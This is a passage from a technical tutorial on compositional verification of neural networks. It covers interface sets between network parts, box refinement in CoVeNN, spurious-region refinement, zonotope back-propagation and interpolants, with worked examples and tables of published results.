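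For positive x, the prefix gives (x, 0), which is in Q only if 1.25x > 1.5, or x > 1.2, outside the permitted range. For negative x, it gives (0, −x), which violates h1 ≥ h2. At x = 0, y is 0. No input reaches Q, so one query removes this triangle. The remaining failures have h2 > h1 and h1 + h2 > 1.5. A second query rules them out in the same way, which completes the proof.

A point check at (1, 0.8) would have removed one point. The region query can still be hard, because the prefix has as many activation patterns as before, and a large suffix may have very many failing polytopes. But it separates these two difficulties, since each query contains the cases of the prefix but not those of the suffix.

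A looser version avoids case analysis by replacing each prefix ReLU with the linear bounds from bound propagation. In the original running example, these bounds give h1 + h2 ≤ 1. Adding the failure condition h1 + h2 > 1.5 leaves a linear program with no solution, which rules out the whole triangle. But if the program had a solution, the result would be inconclusive, because the loosened prefix may reach points that the real one doesn't.

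### Using the failing region to tighten the bounds

A linear program that fails to rule out a violation can still help tighten the verifier's bounds. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea for whole networks. Its method starts with DeepPoly, a verifier that gives every neuron an upper and a lower linear bound. If DeepPoly can't prove the property, the method combines these bounds with the condition that the property fails. The points that satisfy all of these constraints form the potential spurious region. If a linear program shows that the region is empty, the violation is impossible. Otherwise, further linear programs find the smallest and largest value that each input, and each ReLU that could still be on or off, takes within the region. DeepPoly then runs again with these tighter ranges.

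Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two outputs:

- y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.5)

The property is that y2 is greater than y1. The second ReLU is always on, because its sum is at least 0.5. The first has a sum z = x1 − x2 between −2 and 2, so DeepPoly uses the upper bound y1 ≤ z/2 + 1. Subtracting gives

y2 − y1 ≥ 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 + 1.5,

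which is −0.5 when both inputs are −1, so the proof fails.

Now add the condition that the property fails, y2 ≤ y1. Together with the bound above, it requires x1 + 3x2 ≤ −3. The inputs can satisfy this only if x1 lies between −1 and 0 and x2 between −1 and −2/3. Within this region, z lies between −1/3 and 1, a third of its previous range. With the new range, the upper bound on y1 becomes 0.75z + 0.25, and the difference becomes

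y2 − y1 ≥ 0.25x1 + 1.75x2 + 2.25,

which is at least 0.25 everywhere in the smaller region. No violation can occur there, and the linear programs had already excluded violations everywhere else, so the property holds.

The method never needs a specific counterexample, which Yang and colleagues say would be challenging to construct in their setting. They also use continuity to shrink the region they check. The original image has the right label, so if some permitted image had a wrong one, the two labels would tie somewhere between the images. Ruling out ties is therefore enough. In the running example, y is 0 at x = 0 and can't exceed 1.5 anywhere without equaling 1.5 somewhere, so a check could test the line h1 + h2 = 1.5 instead of the whole triangle.

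They tested their tool, DeepSRGR, on 50 handwritten digits for each of four networks, with image changes large enough to be challenging for DeepPoly:

| Hidden layers × neurons in each | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | DeepSRGR's average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 100 | 14 | 35 | 781 s |
| 6 × 100 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 s |
| 6 × 200 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 s |
| 9 × 200 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 s |

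The method proves substantially more properties, but it takes a lot of computing time. The slowest problem took 61,760 seconds (about 17 hours) on a server running up to 96 processes at once. Most of this time was spent solving linear programs. The implementation also ignores floating-point error, because a version of linear programming that accounts for it was too slow for these experiments. A later tool, *ARENA*, rules out several wrong labels at the same time. Its developers report that it is significantly more precise than DeepSRGR and can also find real counterexamples.

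In a split proof, the same programs would contain the bounds for the prefix and the inequalities that define Q. They would be smaller than in DeepSRGR, which has to include every layer, but each failing polytope could need its own set.

### Carrying the failure back to the inputs

The failing region also limits which inputs could produce hidden values inside it. Every point in the running example's triangle has both h1 and h2 above 0.5. The prefix makes h1 larger than 0.5 only when x is above 0.5, and h2 larger than 0.5 only when x is below −0.5. No input satisfies both conditions, so the triangle is unreachable. In a larger network some inputs would usually remain, and the verifier could check only those.

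In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) do this for whole networks without linear programs. They represent sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding fixed vectors to a centre, with each vector multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Each layer changes the centre and the vectors, but the factors keep their meaning. Each approximated ReLU adds a new factor to cover its error. An input and its output therefore share the original factors, so a condition on the output can be rewritten as a condition on the input.

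In the example, the network has two inputs with factors β1 and β2, and the first output is 1 + β1/2 − β2/2. The output is unsafe if it is at least 1.5, which happens when β1 − β2 ≥ 1. The inputs that satisfy this condition form a triangle in one corner of the input square. The triangle covers one eighth of the square, so the other seven eighths are already proved safe. The verifier then computes new bounds for the triangle alone. These are usually tighter because the set is smaller, so the verifier may be able to discard more inputs. If error factors appear in the condition, the method assumes their worst values, so it never discards an unsafe input.

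Koller and colleagues combined this step with a verifier that splits hard problems into subproblems, and compared the results with and without it:

| | ACAS Xu, without | ACAS Xu, with | safeNLP, without | safeNLP, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of subproblems | 1,611 | 652 | 4,402 | 1,529 |
| Longest time for a problem | 32.5 s | 15.1 s | 19.9 s | 12.4 s |
| Longest time per iteration | 119 ms | 303 ms | 54 ms | 89 ms |
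| Problems solved | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.8% | 89.2% |

Each iteration took longer, but the verifier needed so many fewer subproblems that it finished sooner. The extra work let it solve more of the problems in safeNLP, a set about networks that classify sentences, but none of the remaining collision-avoidance problems.

The verifier also uses the shared factors to search for real counterexamples. It sets each factor to whichever extreme pushes the output furthest towards the unsafe set, then runs the network on the corresponding input. Within 50 iterations, this method found counterexamples for 647 of the sentence problems, compared with 257 for a standard attack that changes the input according to the sign of the gradient.

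For a split proof, this suggests keeping the factors when writing down the interface set. If I is a zonotope that shares its factors with X, each failing hidden value comes with a candidate input from which the distance search can start. A box discards this link, so the search has to start without that candidate.

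## Tightening the range of each neuron

Once a check shows that no input reaches a failing region, the interface set must shrink to exclude that region. Cutting a polytope out of a box usually leaves a shape that isn't a box, which complicates the suffix proof. A simpler approach, box refinement, keeps the box and moves its sides inward.

Suppose the box allows neuron i to take values up to u. To lower this bound, a tool can go through four steps:

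1. Propose a smaller bound c.
2. Ask the prefix verifier to prove that hi ≤ c for every permitted input.
3. If the proof succeeds, replace u with c. If it fails, keep u, or use any better bound that the verifier proved along the way.
4. Run the suffix verifier again on the smaller box.

Lower bounds work the same way. The new box is sound because the old box contains R and the proof shows that every point of R also satisfies hi ≤ c. A bad guess for c wastes time but can't remove a reachable value from the box.

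If the verifier finds an input that gives the neuron a value v above c, no valid upper bound is lower than v, so the next guess should lie between v and u. If the verifier resolves every query, guessing the midpoint each time at least halves the gap, so ten queries reduce a gap of 1 to less than 0.001.

### A case that one query solves

Box refinement works on the running example if we add one more layer and move the cut there:

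- h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), as before
- h = ReLU(h1 + h2)
- y = h

The new ReLU leaves h1 + h2 unchanged, because the sum is never negative. The network still computes the absolute value of x, and the limit on y is still 1.5. But the cut now has a single neuron, h, whose reachable set is the interval [0, 1].

Interval arithmetic computes each neuron's range from the ranges in the previous layer. Here it gives [0, 1] for both h1 and h2, so their sum lies in [0, 2], and so does h. With [0, 2] as the interface set, the suffix fails at h = 2. This counterexample is spurious, since no x between −1 and 1 has an absolute value of 2.

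The prefix verifier now tries to prove that h is at most 1. When x is zero or positive, h equals x, and when x is negative, h equals −x. Neither exceeds 1, so the proof succeeds and the interface set shrinks to [0, 1]. The suffix output is then at most 1, which completes the overall proof. A guessed bound of 1.5 would also have worked, but 0.9 would have failed because x = 1 gives h = 1.

(Nothing is saved here, because the suffix only copies h and the query is as hard as the original property. A split can save work only when the suffix has layers of its own.)

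Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 instead of 1 because it treats h1 and h2 as unrelated, although both depend on x. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) calls this the dependency problem and reduces it by cutting the input interval in half and computing a range for each half. In the running example, h2 is 0 on [0, 1] and h1 is 0 on [−1, 0], so interval arithmetic gives h ≤ 1 on both halves, and one halving yields the exact range. For a network with n inputs, however, halving every input interval once produces 2^n pieces.

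*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that searches directly for the largest and smallest values of a network's outputs. It combines gradient descent with linear programming, repeatedly finding a local minimum and eliminating it. Applied to the prefix, with the neurons at the cut as outputs, this method gives the sides of the box.

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) instead bounds the hidden neurons one after another with many small queries. Each query represents only a few ReLUs exactly, using 0/1 variables, and approximates the others with linear constraints. The method uses the solution of a single linear program to choose which ReLUs to represent exactly. The bounds may be looser than those from an exact analysis, but each query has far fewer on/off cases.

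### When the tightest box still fails

No bound query can remove (1, 1) at the original cut, before the added layer. Each neuron reaches 1 for some permitted input, so the square [0, 1] × [0, 1] is already the tightest box around the L, and every valid box includes (1, 1).

The tightest box around R gives each neuron its exact range. Every other valid box contains this one, so box refinement can succeed only if the suffix is safe on all of it. This box can be much larger than R. If a layer has 100 neurons that each range from 0 to 1, and at most one is nonzero at a time, their sum is at most 1 on R but reaches 100 in the box.

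The tightest box is usually unknown, but a quick test can sometimes show that no valid box will complete the proof. The tool runs the prefix on several permitted inputs and records the smallest and largest value of each neuron. These values define a sampled box, which lies inside the tightest box and therefore inside every valid one. If the suffix gives an unacceptable output anywhere in the sampled box, no valid box can complete the proof. For the original cut, the inputs 1 and −1 are enough, because their hidden values (1, 0) and (0, 1) already define the whole square.

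One alternative is to restore part of the prefix. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) starts with a similar simplification. It deletes the incoming connections of selected hidden neurons and treats those neurons as free inputs within precomputed bounds. After a spurious counterexample, it restores some of the deleted connections without changing the bounds.

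In the running example, reconnecting only h2 to x doesn't remove the false counterexample (1, 1), because x = −1 gives h2 = 1 while h1 can still be set to 1. Reconnecting both neurons removes it by restoring the original network, but this puts the entire prefix back into the suffix proof. A constraint that links the neurons, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 1, would exclude (1, 1) without bringing the prefix back.

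### How CoVeNN refines its boxes

CoVeNN, the splitting system in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, applies box refinement to networks with up to about a million neurons. It uses an existing verifier, either NeuralSAT or αβ-CROWN, for every proof.

The method first chooses where to cut the network. It favors cuts at the input of a layer, since existing verifiers handle the resulting parts well, and cuts that few values cross, since these give the interface set fewer dimensions. It also favors later cuts, which Duong and colleagues expect to make the interface set more precise, and parts as large as the verifier can handle, so that there are fewer of them. The choice matters in the running example, where a box is enough at the later cut, which has one neuron instead of two.

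Cutting between layers doesn't help if a single layer is too large. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone take up about 4 gigabytes. It investigates dividing the weights among several processors instead.

After choosing the cuts, CoVeNN uses the verifier to compute a guaranteed range for each neuron at the end of the first part. These ranges become the permitted inputs of the second part, and so on to the output. If the final ranges satisfy the property, CoVeNN reports a proof. Otherwise, it refines the ranges for up to four rounds by default.

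In each round, CoVeNN works through every part except the last. It first uses gradients to search for inputs that make each neuron's value as small or as large as possible. This gives a sampled range, which is usually narrower than the true range because the search can miss the extremes. Proposing the sampled range itself would therefore often fail. The guaranteed range is certain to hold but too wide to be useful, so CoVeNN proposes bounds somewhere between the two:

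- proposed upper bound = U_sample + F × (U_over − U_sample)
- proposed lower bound = L_sample − F × (L_sample − L_over)

U_over and L_over are the guaranteed bounds, and F is a number between 0 and 1. A small F gives a tight guess near the sampled range, and a large F gives a more cautious one.

CoVeNN tries to tighten only the P neurons with the widest proposed ranges. For each one, it runs the verifier to try to prove both bounds. The other neurons keep the ranges they had.

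The verifier's answer is useful even when it can't prove the guess. To check that a neuron's value Y is at most 3, the verifier computes a lower bound on 3 − Y. If this lower bound is 0 or more, the guess holds. If it is −1, the verifier has still proved that 3 − Y ≥ −1, so Y ≤ 4, and CoVeNN uses 4 as the new upper bound. In general, if the guess is c and the verifier's lower bound on c − Y is l, the new upper bound is c − l. If l is positive, this bound is tighter than the guess.

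In the added-layer version of the running example, the guaranteed upper bound on h is 2 and the sampled upper bound is 1. With F = 0.5, CoVeNN would propose 1.5. A verifier using the linear bounds from bound propagation shows that 1.5 − h is at least 0.5, so the new bound is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is the exact maximum of h. At the original cut, the sampled and guaranteed ranges are both [0, 1] for each neuron, so CoVeNN proposes the box it already has, whatever the value of F.

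As printed, the algorithm overwrites the old bound without checking that the new one is tighter, so a very loose bound from the verifier could make the box larger. The result would still be sound, since the verifier has proved the new bound, but keeping the tighter of the two would prevent the box from growing.

### An arithmetic slip in the published example

Duong and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1. The property is that the first output is greater than the second. The cut has two neurons, and these are the ranges at each stage:

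| Stage | First neuron | Second neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed at the start | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
| Sampled | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |
| Proposed, as printed | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 |
| Proposed, recomputed with F = 0.5 | −3.5 to 3.5 | −7 to 7 |
| Guaranteed after repair | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 |

The version submitted to the NeurIPS conference gives F = 0.5, but the printed proposals, 3 and 5, don't match it. That factor would give 2 + 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 3.5 for the first neuron and 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7 for the second. Getting 3 and 5 would take factors of 1/3 and 1/6, respectively. Duong and colleagues' slides on the work still show 3 and 5 but give no factor.

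The slip doesn't affect soundness, because the verifier has to prove the final ranges whatever the guess was. If the verifier can prove 4 and 7, it only needs to loosen the correct guess from 3.5 to 4 and can accept the guess of 7 unchanged. The final box has 56% of the starting box's area (8 × 14 = 112, versus 10 × 20 = 200), and the suffix proof succeeds on it.

### What CoVeNN proved

The main experiment used seven networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Four are ResNets, image classifiers built by stacking copies of a standard block, and the number in each name is the number of blocks. The other three are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and then reconstruct it. Duong and colleagues generated 20 robustness properties for each network, 140 in all. An autoencoder is robust if small changes to an image do not move the reconstruction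 too far from the original image.

Each problem had a limit of one hour. The table shows how many of the 20 properties the system proved for each network, with NeuralSAT as the verifier throughout:

| Network | Layers | Whole network | Split, no refinement | Split with refinement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAE_BASE | 20 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE_WIDE | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE_DEEP | 28 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
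| RESNET6 | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| RESNET12 | 38 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| RESNET18 | 56 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| RESNET36 | 110 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

αβ-CROWN proved 11 properties when it ran on the whole networks. The zeros in the whole-network column are cases where NeuralSAT ran out of memory or time.

Splitting alone added 31 proofs, all for the three deeper ResNets. Refinement added another 50, 41 for the autoencoders and nine for RESNET18. It added none for RESNET12 or RESNET36. RESNET6 fitted in memory without a cut, so it had no interface set to refine.

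Refinement took an average of 2.1 rounds for VAE_BASE, 1.9 for VAE_WIDE and 3.2 for VAE_DEEP, but only 0.5 or 0.6 for each of the deeper ResNets. For VAE_DEEP, refinement was still running at the time limit on 15 of the 20 problems.

The ResNet averages are low partly because some problems needed no refinement. RESNET12 averaged 0.6 rounds over 20 problems, or about 12 rounds in total. Nine problems needed none, so the 11 unsolved ones averaged about one round each. The seven unsolved RESNET36 problems averaged about one and a half. The system allows four rounds, so the time limit probably ended most of these runs. We therefore can't tell whether these problems need something other than a box or just more time.

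The shape of the networks may also explain part of the difference. The autoencoders narrow to a single channel (one grid of values) in the middle, a natural place to cut, whereas the ResNet blocks pass on 32 channels. Tightening a fixed number of neurons per round therefore covers a much larger share of the neurons at the cut in an autoencoder. The published chart appears to show this, with about 91% of neurons tightened for VAE_BASE and 81% for VAE_WIDE, but less than 20% for each of the deeper ResNets.

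The number of properties CoVeNN proved depended on that fixed number, P. With P = 64, it proved 83, because it tightened too few neurons in each round. With P = 256, it proved 91 or 92, depending on F, because the extra queries often used up the hour. It did best with P = 128, proving 95, and changing F from 1/3 to 1/2 there made a difference of only one problem. Duong and colleagues chose these settings on the same 140 problems, so 95 may be a slight overestimate, but even with the worst setting, CoVeNN proved far more than the 45 proved without refinement.

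The choice of verifier mattered mainly for the autoencoders. With αβ-CROWN in place of NeuralSAT, CoVeNN proved 59 properties: 49 for the ResNets, down from 51, and 10 for the autoencoders, down from 44. Duong and colleagues found that several of αβ-CROWN's optimisations don't support a type of layer that the autoencoders use. They also acknowledge that they didn't tune αβ-CROWN as its developers would.

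### What "unknown" leaves open

CoVeNN returns only "proved" or "unknown". NeuralSAT can return a counterexample when it runs on a whole network, but when the last part of a split network fails on some hidden values, CoVeNN does not check whether any allowed input produces them. If the property is false, CoVeNN refines until it runs out of rounds or time and then returns "unknown".

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 140 properties, and 42 of them remained unsolved under every verifier and setting Duong and colleagues tried. Some of the 42 may be false, and for those, searching for a real counterexample would be a better use of the hour.

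### Choosing which neuron to tighten

CoVeNN selects neurons by the width of their ranges. Width is easy to compute, but it doesn't show how much a neuron affects the output. Consider a suffix with two inputs:

y = 0.01a + 5b

The property is that y is at most 3. The guaranteed ranges are 0 to 10 for a and 0 to 1 for b. Although a's range is ten times as wide, it can change the output by at most 0.1, while b can change it by 5. Suppose that the true ranges are half as wide, 0 to 5 for a and 0 to 0.5 for b. Tightening each neuron as far as possible gives:

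| Neurons tightened | Upper bound on a | Upper bound on b | Highest y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 10 | 1 | 5.1 |
| a only | 5 | 1 | 5.05 |
| b only | 10 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

Tightening b completes the proof, while tightening a barely helps. But a system that tightens only the widest neuron in each round will always choose a, because a's range can never become narrower than 5 and b's is never wider than 1. Setting P = 2 solves this example, but in a layer with thousands of neurons, the ones that matter to the proof may still fall outside the widest 128.

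Width also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the neuron's range becomes ten times as wide, so it moves up CoVeNN's ranking.

NeuralSAT uses a different rule within its own search, where it tries to show that a ReLU is always on or always off. It favours neurons with a lower or upper bound close to zero. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum lies between −0.1 and 8, raising the lower bound to 0 lets the verifier treat the ReLU as linear. This reduces the number of on/off cases, but it doesn't identify which side of an interface box makes the suffix fail.

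A counterexample from the suffix verifier can identify it. In the example above, the verifier might return a = 10 and b = 1, where y is 5.1 and exceeds the limit by 2.1. Suppose that sampling has found inputs with a = 5 and b = 0.5. No valid upper bound can be lower than these values, so they limit how much a bound query could reduce the output:

- for a, 0.01 × (10 − 5) = 0.05
- for b, 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5

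These scores rank b first. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz similarly multiply a weight by a difference in value to decide which neuron to take out of a merged one. The counterexample also shows which side of each range to tighten. Both weights are positive here and the property sets an upper limit, so only the upper bounds matter. CoVeNN would query the lower bounds as well.

If the suffix contains ReLUs, each neuron's effect on the output depends on which ReLUs are active. The gradient of the output at the counterexample can then replace the fixed weights, but the scores become estimates because the gradient may change as the bounds move.

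The submitted version of CoVeNN doesn't use counterexamples in this way. Duong and colleagues list it as future work, to find which dimensions of the interface set need tightening. Li and colleagues already use counterexamples to guide which neurons to split into cases, in verifiers that treat the network as a whole.

For a linear suffix, the scores also show when to stop tightening. Their total is the most that all bound queries together could reduce the output at the counterexample. In the example above, the total is 2.55, which is more than the excess of 2.1, so a box may still work. For (1, 1) at the original cut of the running example, both scores are 0 because the samples already reach the sides of the box. The output exceeds its limit by 0.5, and no change to the range of either neuron can remove that excess.

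## Adding constraints that link several neurons

At the original cut of the running example, the single inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 1 removes (1, 1), which no box can do. The sum never exceeds 1 on the L-shaped reachable set R, so the half-space contains all of R but excludes (1, 1), whose sum is 2.

Adding the inequality to the square leaves the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The suffix computes h1 + h2, which is at most 1 on the triangle, so the suffix obligation holds and the proof is complete. Any limit on the sum from 1 to 1.5 would have worked.

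Here the new constraint is almost the same as the property, because the suffix only adds the two neurons. The constraint is more useful with the earlier suffix y = h1 + h2 + ¼ ReLU(h1 − h2), which needed two region queries. On the triangle, h1 − h2 is at most 1, so y is at most 1.25, and one half-space replaces both queries.

In general, a half-space has the form

a1h1 + a2h2 + … + anhn ≤ b.

A tool can check a half-space by adding one linear neuron to the end of the prefix, with the half-space's coefficients as its weights, and using the verifier to prove that the neuron's value never exceeds b. This is the same kind of query as for a single neuron's range.

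The inequality helps only if the suffix verifier can use it. The smallest box around the triangle is the original square, so a verifier that keeps only one range per neuron would still compute an upper bound of 2 for y.

### Choosing the coefficients

A box around the values of n neurons has 2n sides to tighten, but a half-space can face in infinitely many directions. The tool uses the counterexample h* to narrow the choice. It runs the prefix on some permitted inputs, records the hidden values, and looks for a direction in which h* lies further out than all the recorded values.

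One way to choose a constraint is to find the point nearest to h* in the convex hull of the recorded points (the smallest convex set that contains them), and use the direction from that point to h* to weight the neurons. In the running example, suppose the recorded points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point of their hull nearest to (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), so both neurons get equal weight. The largest recorded value of h1 + h2 is 1, which suggests the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 1.

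The suggested constraint is only a guess until the prefix verifier proves it for every permitted input. If the tool had sampled only x = 0 and x = 1, it would have recorded (0, 0) and (1, 0). The nearest point to (1, 1) would be (1, 0), and the tool would suggest h2 ≤ 0. This constraint separates the samples from the counterexample, but x = −1 violates it by giving h2 = 1.

Using such a guess without proving it can make a false property look true. With the suffix y = h1 + 2h2, the network outputs 2 at x = −1, which exceeds the limit of 1.5. But if the interface set includes the false constraint h2 ≤ 0, y is at most 1 on that set, so the suffix proof succeeds.

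When a guess fails, the verifier may return x = −1 as the reason, which adds (0, 1) to the recorded points and makes the next direction the right one. Sometimes the direction is right and only the limit is wrong. For example, from x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, the guess would be h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5. The verifier can prove a limit of 1 instead, which still excludes (1, 1).

The same check applies to any direction, including differences between pairs of neurons recorded from data. But no direction can remove a point inside the convex hull of R. For example, the value (0.5, 0.5) is unreachable, but it lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every half-space that contains both also contains it.

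### Interpolants

A solver that proves two formulas contradictory can often produce a suitable constraint from the proof itself. The constraint is called a Craig interpolant. Suppose that formulas A and B can't both be true. An interpolant is a formula I with three properties:

- A implies I.
- I and B can't both be true.
- I mentions only variables that occur in both A and B.

For a split network, let A be the constraint that x lies in X and h = N1(x), and let B be the constraint that N2(h) violates P. A and B share only the hidden values h. The first property of I is the prefix obligation, and the second is the suffix obligation. An interpolant is therefore an interface set written as a formula.

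*Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2025) describes the same use for ordinary programs. Its example computes Fibonacci numbers in a loop, and the proof must show that the result is never negative. If we cut the program between two passes through the loop, one interpolant is b ≥ 1, where b is a program variable. The code before the cut guarantees that b ≥ 1, which is all we need to know about that code to finish the proof.

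In Boolean logic, an interpolant exists whenever A and B contradict each other. Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2025), in *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic*, give an example that amounts to the following:

- A: p, q and r are all true.
- B: s is true, and p and q are both false.

The shared variables are p and q, and there are exactly four different interpolants: "p and q", "p", "q", and "p or q". The strongest, "p and q", describes exactly the values that A allows, so it corresponds to the reachable set R. The weakest, "p or q", excludes only the values that B allows, so it corresponds to the safe set S. Koopmann and colleagues note that joining two interpolants with "and" or "or" always gives another interpolant. Likewise, the intersection or union of two valid interface sets is valid.

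The circuit example from earlier shows how a proof yields an interpolant. The internal signals are p = (a and b) and q = (a or b), and the two circuits disagree only when p is 1 and q is 0. The proof needs two facts from A, "not p, or a" and "not a, or q", and two from B, "p" and "not q". It proceeds by resolution, which combines two such statements by cancelling a variable that is positive in one and negated in the other:

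1. "Not p, or a" and "not a, or q" give "not p, or q".
2. Combining this with "p" gives "q".
3. Combining this with "not q" gives a contradiction.

A standard algorithm, due to McMillan, attaches a formula to each statement in the proof. The formula for a statement from A is initially the part that uses shared variables, here "not p" for the first statement and "q" for the second. The formula for a statement from B is initially "true". When a step combines two statements by cancelling a variable, the algorithm joins their formulas with "or" if the variable occurs only in A, and with "and" otherwise.

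Step 1 cancels a, which occurs only in A, and produces "not p, or q". Steps 2 and 3 add only "and true", so that clause is the final interpolant. It excludes the impossible setting p = 1, q = 0 and allows the other three. The input b doesn't affect the result because the proof never used it.

### Interpolants from linear inequalities

For linear inequalities, the proof is a weighted sum. Farkas' lemma states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply them by nonnegative weights and add them up to get something plainly false, such as 0 ≤ −2. The part of the sum that comes from A is an interpolant. Rümmer illustrates this with four inequalities:

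- A: y ≥ 1 and z ≥ x + 2y + 2
- B: x ≥ 0 and z ≤ 2

Twice the first inequality plus the other three gives 0 ≤ −2. The part from A is

2(y − 1) + (z − x − 2y − 2) ≥ 0,

which simplifies to z ≥ x + 4. This contradicts B, since B requires x ≥ 0 and z ≤ 2. The variable y has disappeared, as it must: y doesn't occur in B, so the terms from A have to cancel it among themselves.

The running example works in the same way. Here A consists of the two upper lines from bound propagation, and B is the failure condition:

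- A: h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2
- B: h1 + h2 > 1.5

Adding the two inequalities from A cancels x and leaves h1 + h2 ≤ 1, which contradicts B. A slight extension of Farkas' lemma covers strict inequalities. The half-space that completed the proof at the start of the section is therefore an interpolant, and the tool doesn't have to guess its direction. The two upper lines hold for every permitted input, and so does their sum, so the half-space needs no separate prefix query.

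The linear program that earlier ruled out the whole triangle also provides a half-space that contains R and excludes the triangle. When a solver finds such a program infeasible, the weights that prove the infeasibility define the half-space.

Interpolating the entire prefix against the entire suffix would be circular, because it requires a proof that the two contradict each other, which is already a proof of the property. To save work, the tool has to use a smaller query, such as the prefix against one failing polytope Q. The resulting interpolant contains R and excludes Q, and the tool can intersect it with the old interface set.

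With the suffix y = h1 + h2 + ¼ ReLU(h1 − h2), for example, the failing points with h1 ≥ h2 satisfy 1.25h1 + 0.75h2 > 1.5. Multiplying the two upper lines by 1.25 and 0.75 and adding them gives

1.25h1 + 0.75h2 ≤ 1 + 0.25x ≤ 1.25,

where the last step uses x ≤ 1. This half-space removes every failing point with h1 ≥ h2 in one step.

### How case splits affect size and shape

If the upper lines are too loose to rule out Q, the solver has to consider which prefix neurons are on or off. Rümmer gives the rules for combining the interpolants from separate cases. The solver joins them with "or" if it split on something in A, and with "and" if it split on something in B.

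Splitting a prefix neuron makes the interface set a union, because different inputs can fall into different cases and the set has to contain the hidden values from all of them. Splitting a suffix neuron adds another constraint to satisfy, because the suffix must be safe in every case.

The shape of the interpolant depends on which proof the solver finds. Suppose the suffix in the running example failed whenever h1 and h2 were both at least 0.75. When x ≥ 0, h2 is 0, so the solver can use h2 ≤ 0 to reach a contradiction. When x ≤ 0, it can use h1 ≤ 0. The interpolant is then "h2 ≤ 0 or h1 ≤ 0", which within the square is exactly the L. But the solver could also have used h1 + h2 ≤ 1 in both cases, which would have given a single half-space.

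With k undecided prefix neurons, the union can have up to 2^k pieces. Writing the interpolant as a compact formula doesn't always avoid the problem. Koopmann and colleagues give the example of n conditions of the form "p_i or q_i", all of which must hold. The formula is short, but listing its cases separately takes at least 2^n entries, more than a million for n = 20. A suffix verifier that accepts one convex piece at a time would require the same expansion.

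A tool can sometimes replace the union with one half-space that contains all the pieces and still excludes Q. This simplifies the suffix proof but lets some unreachable values back in.

### Searching from the prefix: binarized networks

In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) split a network and used the failure of one part to constrain the other. Nearly all the weights and hidden values in a binarized network are −1 or 1, so a Boolean formula can represent the network exactly, and a SAT solver can search for values of the variables that make the formula true. They checked whether changing each pixel by at most ε could make the network give a wrong label.

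They describe a cut after the first block of layers. The first formula covers the permitted changes and the prefix, and the second covers the suffix and the condition that the label is wrong. The loop has four steps:

1. The solver finds a permitted input and the hidden vector it produces.
2. It tests whether the suffix gives a wrong label for that vector. If so, the input is a real counterexample.
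3. Otherwise, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the vector's bits that is enough to rule out a wrong label.
4. The loop adds a constraint to the prefix formula that blocks every vector sharing those bits, and returns to step 1.

Suppose the cut has 10 bits and the core contains 4 of them. The label is right whenever these 4 bits have their current values, whatever the other 6 are, so the loop blocks 2^6 = 64 vectors at once. The core is an interpolant between the statement that the hidden vector has these 10 bit values and the statement that the suffix fails.

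This loop never meets a spurious counterexample, because every vector it tests comes from a permitted input. It removes vectors that are reachable but harmless. If the prefix formula eventually has no solutions left, the property holds. The blocked vectors then form a valid interface set: they include every reachable vector, and the suffix is safe on all of them. (As with circuit signals, the loop must end.)

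Narodytska and colleagues compared the loop with giving the same SAT solver the formula for the whole network. They used three sets of handwritten digits, one plain, one with each digit rotated at random and one with pieces of photographs as backgrounds. Each network had four internal blocks, with 200 neurons in the first and 100 in each of the others, followed by an output block. There were 200 images per set, with a limit of 300 seconds each:

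| Digits | ε | Solved directly | Solved by the loop | Average time, direct | Average time, loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1 | 180 | 171 | 77.3 s | 34.1 s |
| Plain | 3 | 187 | 181 | 77.6 s | 35.1 s |
| Plain | 5 | 191 | 188 | 79.5 s | 36.3 s |
| Rotated | 1 | 179 | 197 | 57.4 s | 13.5 s |
| Rotated | 3 | 193 | 198 | 61.5 s | 13.7 s |
| Rotated | 5 | 196 | 198 | 62.7 s | 13.7 s |
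| Photo background | 1 | 191 | 191 | 18.3 s | 12.8 s |
| Photo background | 3 | 107 | 119 | 43.8 s | 44.6 s |
| Photo background | 5 | 104 | 116 | 48.8 s | 47.4 s |

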